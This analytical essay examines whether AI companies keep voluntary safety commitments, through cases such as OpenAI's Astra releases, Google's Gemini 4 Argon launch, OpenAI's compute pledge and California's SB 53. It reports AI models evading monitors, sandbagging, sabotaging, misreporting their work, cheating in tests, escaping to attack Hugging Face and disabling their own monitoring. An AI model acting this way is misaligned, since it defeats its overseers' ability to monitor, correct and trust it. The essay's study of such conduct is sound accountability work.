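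OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced that the model might be at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had been slowing the release. Most users received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers got the full abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company would not have needed to spend so much on monitoring or annoy its paying users if it only wanted to advertise Astra, although the "Critical" label also implies that no earlier OpenAI model was as good at finding flaws.

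Whether the safeguards were good enough is harder to judge. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk "sufficiently", without giving a figure, and then decided that it had. Its evidence was mostly a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got past the model's own refusals, before any outside filter was applied, and an attacker can try many times.

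OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment, with a planted opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the opportunity in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the opportunity as a test would also avoid cheating.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives reason to take that possibility seriously. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from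 tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. It also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

OpenAI released Astra, its most dangerous model, while one of the main safeguards around it was getting weaker. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, since no outsider could have discovered it. OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour more than makes up for the weaker safeguard. It may well be right, but outsiders have to rely on the judgment of the company that wanted to release the model.

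### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Rai, it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks.

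In the remarks these outlets quoted, Jain did not name a capability threshold, but the framework could still have played a part. On 1 September OpenAI had interpreted it to mean that a model at the Critical level needs protection against its own unauthorised actions as well as against misuse by customers. A successor to Astra that exceeded its instructions would do badly by that standard. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o affair that bad behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI let good metrics outweigh doubts in April 2025 but did not let a gain in persistence do so in September 2026, which suggests that it had learned something, whether or not anyone cited the promise.

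The timing suggests another explanation for the cancellation. Eight days earlier a research model had got onto the internet, and training was still suspended. The press and politicians were scrutinising OpenAI, so another incident would have been especially damaging. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards, but commercial judgement also favoured cancelling. A programming assistant that misreports its work is a bad product, and OpenAI already had a better-behaved one on sale. By cancelling the launch, it lost an upgrade just before its developer conference, a real loss but much smaller than having nothing to sell.

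Less evidence is available about Meta. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in Muse, one of its newest families, over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it served as an example of companies managing well enough on their own. His account may be accurate, but without the original release date, the test the model failed or the rule that applied, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model was delayed for safety or was simply late.

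### Gemini 4 Argon

Google temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public on 30 September but gave it to early testers and to trusted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Thirteen days later, on 13 October, it opened the model to developers, businesses and some paying subscribers, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026).

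Google's Frontier Safety Framework called for an assessment and an internal approval before the wider release. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google said it assessed Argon under the framework for risks including malicious use and misalignment. In the safety report passage that thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons information, or the lower, "tracked" level for evading human oversight.

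The word "approaching" is useful for Google because the framework's strongest requirements take effect when a model reaches a critical level, and it is less clear what Google owes the public when a model may be getting close. Google added safeguards anyway. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* lists four areas Google wanted to strengthen before the wider release: defences against misuse, defences against hidden instructions in documents and websites, monitoring for misalignment, and isolation of the environments where the model works.

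During those 13 days, the trusted specialists and Google's own teams used Argon without its cyber safeguards, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. The main protection against misuse in this group was Google's choice of whom to trust. The framework's exception for small releases allows such use without safeguards.

The framework is one plausible cause of the staged release, but the US government is another. Google wrote that it was gradually expanding access while taking part in the government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. Pichai had signed the White House accord the day before the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted models with strong cyber abilities, so an unrestricted launch would have made Google look careless.

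A chip shortage may have contributed to the gradual launch, but it seems unlikely to have been the main reason. Pichai did tell Kantrowitz in October that Google was "capacity constrained" in serving Argon. But Google also launched the model at half its standard price until the end of November and offered free access to 10,000 scientists, which would tend to increase demand. Google was also under competitive pressure to release the model sooner, since its flagship was already months late. That makes even a short restriction somewhat more impressive, though 13 days is not much time to strengthen four kinds of safeguard, and Google had promised wider access "as soon as possible".

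Google's reporting has improved since the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google described its approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the model's wider release. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

The report also covers the danger that AI might speed up its own development. Google found that models were automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. Pichai sounded more dramatic when he described to Kantrowitz a "steep point of inflection" after Google gave Argon to its developers, though he added that the company was "pretty far" from full self-improvement. Both accounts could be true, because engineers can write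 code much faster without AI research as a whole speeding up as much. But Google's lower threshold for AI research depends on the difference between those two speedups, and only Google has the data to measure it.

Thezvi found other weaknesses in the report. Google switched between two earlier models when making comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. Argon also recognises tests more often than its predecessors, and can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. In reasoning that Thezvi quotes, Argon rejects a plan to tamper with a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well, but its reason for doing so might not apply when it thinks nobody is studying it.

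Thezvi thought the practical decisions of the three main laboratories had been reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything". The companies increasingly run many tests and then form an overall judgement, which works only if the people making the judgement care about safety. Outsiders have little evidence of their own to check that judgement against. Kumari noted in November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

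### The cases against the three tests

An asterisk marks an answer that rests on the company's word alone.

| Decision | Did the company do what it had said? | Did it act because it had said so? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards | Yes, under a security standard it had just narrowed | Probably, since the smaller model released that day did not get them | Partly. Users can test the filters, but not the security of the weights* |
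| Claude Mythos Preview: limited release | Its framework did not require this | No | Yes for the limits on access, less so for the reasons* |
| GPT-4o: release despite doubts | No, the model broke OpenAI's rule against flattery | The rule had no effect on the launch* | Users saw the flattery, but not the testers' warnings* |
| OpenAI: pauses after the incidents of July and September | It had made no specific promise to pause after an incident | No, the incidents prompted them | Partly. METR and Redwood reviewed some systems, but had not verified the repairs* |
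| Anthropic: pause in the summer of 2026 | It had made no specific promise to pause after an incident | No, the incidents are the likelier cause | No* |
| GPT-6 Astra: stricter controls and limited cyber access | Yes, if its safeguards were sufficient* | Partly. The monitoring of all its tool use followed from the threshold* | Yes for the limits on access, no for the controls during training* |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled release | Yes, it had promised to let bad behaviour block a launch | Unclear | Yes for the cancellation, no for the test results* |
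| Gemini 4 Argon: restricted, then wider release | Apparently* | Possibly, alongside government access and rivals' example | Yes for the two stages and the published report, no for the standard Argon had to meet* |
| Muse: delay | Unclear | Unclear | No* |

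## Why would a company keep a costly promise that nobody enforces?

Promises alone explain few of the delays and restrictions of 2025 and 2026. A company may still have selfish reasons to keep a promise that no court or regulator would enforce, but the evidence from other industries is discouraging. American chemical companies that adopted a voluntary code in 1989 then cut their toxic emissions no faster than companies outside it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety research, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

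### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A company that keeps a costly promise may find it easier to hire and retain staff. Many AI researchers worry about the technology, and the best can choose where they work. Business customers may prefer a supplier they can trust, and legislators may leave an industry alone if it seems to control itself. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found such codes only in industries that the public or the government thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

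Breaking the promise has more immediate rewards. The company can release a model weeks earlier and win customers before a competitor does, or use its chips for a product instead of research.

Let G be the company's gain from breaking the promise, p the chance of being caught, and L the loss if it is caught. A company that cares only about its own money will keep the promise if

G < p × L

In a hypothetical case, breaking a promise would earn a company $200 million, and being caught would cost it $500 million in lost staff, lost customers and stricter regulation. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of being caught is 40%, so the company does better by keeping its promise only if the chance is higher. At 20%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the loss from being caught would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the company.

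A company is "caught" only if outsiders learn the facts, agree that it broke its promise, and care enough to act. If the facts have a 60% chance of coming out, but people then have only a one in three chance of agreeing on what the promise meant, p falls back to 20%. A company can therefore protect itself with vague wording as well as with secrecy. For example, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", so people could argue about whether it needed a model card even though it was public knowledge that it had none.

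Some of the loss may also fall on other companies. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. If competitors bear half of the $500 million loss in the example, the company's own expected loss at a 60% probability is only $150 million, and it will break the promise after all.

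### What the calculation leaves out

Some leaders would keep a promise that nobody could check, because they think it protects people or would be ashamed to break it. But their convictions can also give them a reason to break one. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it argued that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. A chief executive who believes this can drop a commitment with a clear conscience.

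The formula also leaves out losses that fall on the public. If releasing a model early adds $5 billion of expected harm to the public (another invented figure), the company's calculation doesn't change unless customers, courts or legislators make it pay for some of that harm. So a company may have little reason to keep the promises that matter most to the public.

A company can also withdraw its promise openly, as Google did with its exclusion for weapons. It can then no longer be caught breaking the rule, but its reputation is certain to suffer. If withdrawal costs $150 million in the example, the company comes out $50 million ahead by withdrawing, even when it could expect to lose money from a secret breach. Better detection would stop companies from secretly breaking the promises they still have, but it would not by itself stop them from withdrawing promises, and they might respond by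 making fewer.

Finally, people within a company have different incentives to keep a promise. The executive who gets credit for an early launch may have left by the time the damage appears, while the engineers who took the job because of the promise may mind most if it is broken. Whether the company keeps its word depends partly on which of them controls the decision.

### Decoupling and ethics washing

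If the chance of detection is low, a company can benefit from a promise without keeping it. The idea of decoupling, or separating formal policy from daily work, goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly because other people expect them to. A policy, a committee or a new department makes the organisation look legitimate. Following the policy closely might disrupt the work, so managers keep the two apart and avoid checking whether they match. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the policy may believe in it but have no authority over the people who build the product.

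"Ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", is a harsher charge than decoupling. Critics who use it allege that a company publishes ethical principles to look responsible, and often to persuade governments that they needn't legislate. Records of what a company did can reveal decoupling, but ethics washing also involves a motive, which is much harder to prove. Google's record in the Bard case doesn't establish ethics washing, and it fits decoupling only loosely, because the review took place and probably affected the terms of the launch.

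*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by business school researchers King and Lenox, describes how a shared code can make matters worse. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could use the differences to work out which companies were careless. Once every company has adopted the same code, they look alike. A careless company can then use its membership as protection, arguing after an accident that it was following accepted practice. This works only while outsiders can't see what members do.

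Defenders of public promises reply that even an insincere one gives employees and critics a standard to invoke. A congressman invoked the AI Principles against Dragonfly, Google DeepMind employees invoked them against military work, and British lawmakers invoked the Seoul commitments against Gemini 2.5 Pro. King and Lenox list other ways a code might work without penalties: executives may feel embarrassed before their peers, staff may absorb new values, and companies may learn better methods from each other.

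The reply is partly right. It's much easier to accuse a company of breaking a rule it wrote itself, so a clear public standard raises p in the formula. But Google responded to the complaints about military work by deleting the rule, and a critic who invokes a standard still needs someone with the power to act on the complaint.

### The chemical industry's experiment

The American chemical industry tested these ideas on a large scale. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

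The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A member had to work on "ongoing reduction" of its waste, for example, but chose its own targets. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the member's chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

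King and Lenox used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, and measured how quickly members and non-members improved.

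Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme. So were companies that polluted more than similar ones, as one would expect if some of them wanted the insurance. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's simpler estimates, members improved slightly more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, but that method provides little evidence here because few companies joined or left the programme in those years.

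The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company that advertised its progress was probably telling the truth. But in one estimate, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the companies outside it.

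The study has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The simpler estimates of relative improvement explained less than 7% of the variation between companies. The codes also covered more than emissions. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members cut pollution faster than their competitors, not that it made them worse.

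### Did outside checks help?

By October 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). From 2005 it required all members to have their systems certified by a third party.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared plants in the programme with other chemical plants before and after third-party certification was introduced, correcting for companies' choice of whether to belong. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on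 the number or severity of accidents over the same years at 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 companies.

Certification may have helped even though the result isn't significant. Serious accidents are rare, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect even with more than 10,000 observations. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expects outside auditors to solve the problem by themselves. One likely reason is that the auditors were checking management systems. If a system doesn't limit a factory's emissions, an auditor can certify it while the emissions stay the same. The outside reviews that Anthropic promised have the same limitation.

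King took a more hopeful view of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a government report that said his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. He argues that successful schemes often use third parties, but also depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The later findings are easier to reconcile with his point about outside pressure than with his point about third parties.

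The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still runs Responsible Care. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Because these figures cover only members, they can't show whether the programme caused the fall.

### Nuclear power's peer reviews

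Self-regulation seems to have gone better in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced people to inspect its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the book *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could ruin the prospects of all the others.

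Every plant also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission. The commission could then make its own inspection, and in one of the cases it ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored a bad review therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

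Rees names other differences between the nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. These differences make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the peer reviews. Rees also studied one industry in detail, without a comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members, and the regulator and the fear of another Three Mile Island also influenced companies during the same years.

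### Is AI more like chemicals or nuclear power?

The AI industry's structure looks more like that of nuclear power. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they know a great deal about each other. An accident at one could bring regulation on all of them, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. AI companies also face pressure from their staff, probably more than companies in either of the older industries, because a few researchers can take valuable skills to a competitor.

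AI companies' incentives are closer to those of chemical companies than to those of nuclear plant operators. They compete fiercely, and a few weeks' delay can matter. Their frameworks mostly prescribe procedures and let the companies assess their own compliance, much as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did. American AI companies have no regulator that can shut down a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant, though some laws now impose fines.

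AI is also much harder to measure than either. King and Lenox could study pollution because the law made thousands of factories report it every year, in pounds, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for how well a company guards its model weights, or how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure, since a careless company may go years without one.

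The comparison is not enough to predict how a particular AI company will behave. Chemical companies could cut their emissions with known equipment, whereas some AI safeguards don't exist yet, so an AI company's missed promise is more often an honest failure. But both histories suggest that reputation alone works badly, and that a promise is stronger if someone outside the company can detect and punish a breach.

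### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which in practice is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise was expensive because OpenAI needed the same chips for its products. It probably helped the company recruit, since the announcement was partly a job advertisement.

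OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total. The promise had a number and a deadline, but it was hard to test because OpenAI did not publish the original amount, a yearly schedule or a method of counting.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never learned how to calculate its share. One of his sources described several possible readings of the promise. If the chips OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year, an invented figure, the team would be due 20 units a year on one reading, or 80 over four years. On another, it would be due 5 a year, or 20 in total. On a third, OpenAI could provide 1 or 2 units a year for three years and then about 15 in the last. A team that received 2 units in its first year would be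 18 units short on the first reading but on schedule on the third.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its budget came from the company's normal quarterly allocation, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work. Most thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start.

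In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". In September, William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

The accounts agree, and two of the people gave their names, but none of them published figures, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. So it's well established that the team was refused computing power it wanted, and it probably got far less than most readers of the announcement would have expected. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise covered.

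In a July 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% computing pledge and, if not, what share it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). It also claimed that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

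The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described that as additional to its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If it now counts ordinary product safety towards the 20%, it has changed the promise. It has also replaced "four years" with "multiple years", which removes the deadline. The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still make up any shortfall, though not through the team it created for this work.

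The formula helps explain why the promise was so fragile. Chips were scarce, so G was large. The team members were best placed to notice a breach, but OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity, often a large part of their pay, if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix it. But employees could not count on OpenAI not enforcing it, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their equity. The agreements lowered the chance of detection, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended this.

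The story about OpenAI's computing pledge came out within a year anyway. OpenAI lost a number of safety researchers, including its co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024), though they didn't all leave because of the pledge. These departures hurt the company, but it could evidently withstand them.

OpenAI has since made a promise that outsiders can check more easily. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The sum is fixed, and another organisation administers the grant and can confirm that the money arrived. But $7.5 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so keeping this promise is little evidence that OpenAI would keep an expensive one.

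Constantin (2026) reported the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This overhead is no evidence that OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge. The two figures are easy to confuse, but they are shares of different things.

Outsiders can now catch some kinds of breach more easily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its systems from the inside. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, for instance, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The first assessments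 cover model alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to show what happened to the 20%. OpenAI could show this itself by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of it has gone to alignment research each year since.

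## Can laws, auditors and employees hold companies to their word?

A company's voluntary promise becomes enforceable if a law requires the company to keep it, or if a court finds that the promise misled people. California is trying both routes. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine a large AI developer that does not follow its own safety framework. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, partly because he considers the company's safety assurances deceptive. No fine under the new law had become public by early December, and no court has ruled on the lawsuit. The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord instead.

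### Fines for breaking a framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Most of its duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer of frontier AI models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for violations,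 which carry penalties of up to $1 million each, depending on severity.

The legislature listed the subjects a framework must cover but left the thresholds and safeguards to the company. A company can therefore satisfy the law with a weak framework, or replace a strong one with a weak one if it publishes its reasons. It can't lawfully ignore a promise that remains in its framework, so the law targets decoupling more than low standards.

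*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's grades, states that what constitutes a violation "remains legally unclear". A company that skips a test its framework promises before every release has clearly broken the framework. But if Google's reviewers find a risk "acceptable" and the attorney general disagrees, he might have to show that they never really reached that judgement, or only that it was unreasonable. No court has yet decided which. It is also unclear whether a safeguard missing for 30 days counts as one violation or 30.

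Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally, though companies must give the state confidential summaries. Companies now have to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm. They may therefore not have to report a model's escape if it injures nobody, unless it falls under a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

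A fine of $1 million is also small. If breaking a promise earned a company $200 million, even a fine it was sure to pay would hardly affect its decision. An official finding that the company broke the law might hurt it more than the fine, because customers, staff and courts in other cases would take notice.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier disputed OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, made the most detailed public allegation so far under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments the company had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

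OpenAI, like Anthropic, has two frameworks: the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the Fortune story, under the second framework OpenAI is to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each danger gets a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the major models OpenAI had released since May.

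OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the gravest risks. It said the governance framework explains how its practices match what regulators require. The reply answers part of the complaint, since OpenAI published a cyber assessment of Astra and rated it at the highest level. The reply is weaker on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk separately, so OpenAI has no equivalent result to cite.

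The allegation is unusually easy to check because anyone can look for the levels in the system cards. But OpenAI may have assigned them internally, and then the dispute is whether the framework required it to publish them. A court could settle that by reading the framework, whereas nobody could settle it when the frameworks were purely voluntary. However, The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, and the attorney general has not publicly acted on its complaint.

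### The European Union and New York

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations of many models, with exceptions such as when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

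New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Normally within 15 days | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours |
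| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 1 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Attorney general | EU AI Office | New state office and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with worldwide revenue of $100 billion, the European maximum would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. The European system also lets a regulator demand documents and evaluate a model itself. But it gives the public less information, because a company sends its full framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. In California the public gets the framework, but no agency routinely checks whether the company follows it.

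### Suing over a safety statement

Laws against deception can apply to promises that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers, even if the misleading statement was voluntary. However, the statement must be specific enough to be false. A claim that a company cares about safety would probably be too vague, but a claim that staff monitor every test of a dangerous model could be specific enough.

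California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. Both areas of law are much older than SB 53.

The case grew out of July's attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The company replied that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory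 has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the total could be far higher if the court counted the people OpenAI misled. His other requests are more important. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

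Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, quoted the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho as saying the case could also produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. A voluntary promise gives outsiders no such power. Myrow added that the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial.

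Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman falsely assured users that the product was safe while ignoring experts' warnings. At least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users before Bonta filed his case, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on Hugging Face. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into the whole industry, but such inquiries can take years. Private plaintiffs have also sued. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) mentions a class action alleging that the attack broke California's computer crime law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

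Deception law punishes the gap between what a company claims and what it does, so a company can reduce its exposure by claiming less. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's own reports, including its admission in October that internal agents had disabled monitoring. A rival that published nothing would have given him less evidence. Mandatory reporting, as in SB 53, partly corrects this because failing to report also becomes a violation. The nuisance claim also helps because it concerns the danger rather than what OpenAI said about it.

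### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document that press reports have called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These names refer to the same document, since National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as the first name followed by the second.

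Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
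3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

Unlike many earlier promises, the accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The signatories also agreed to meet to develop shared standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

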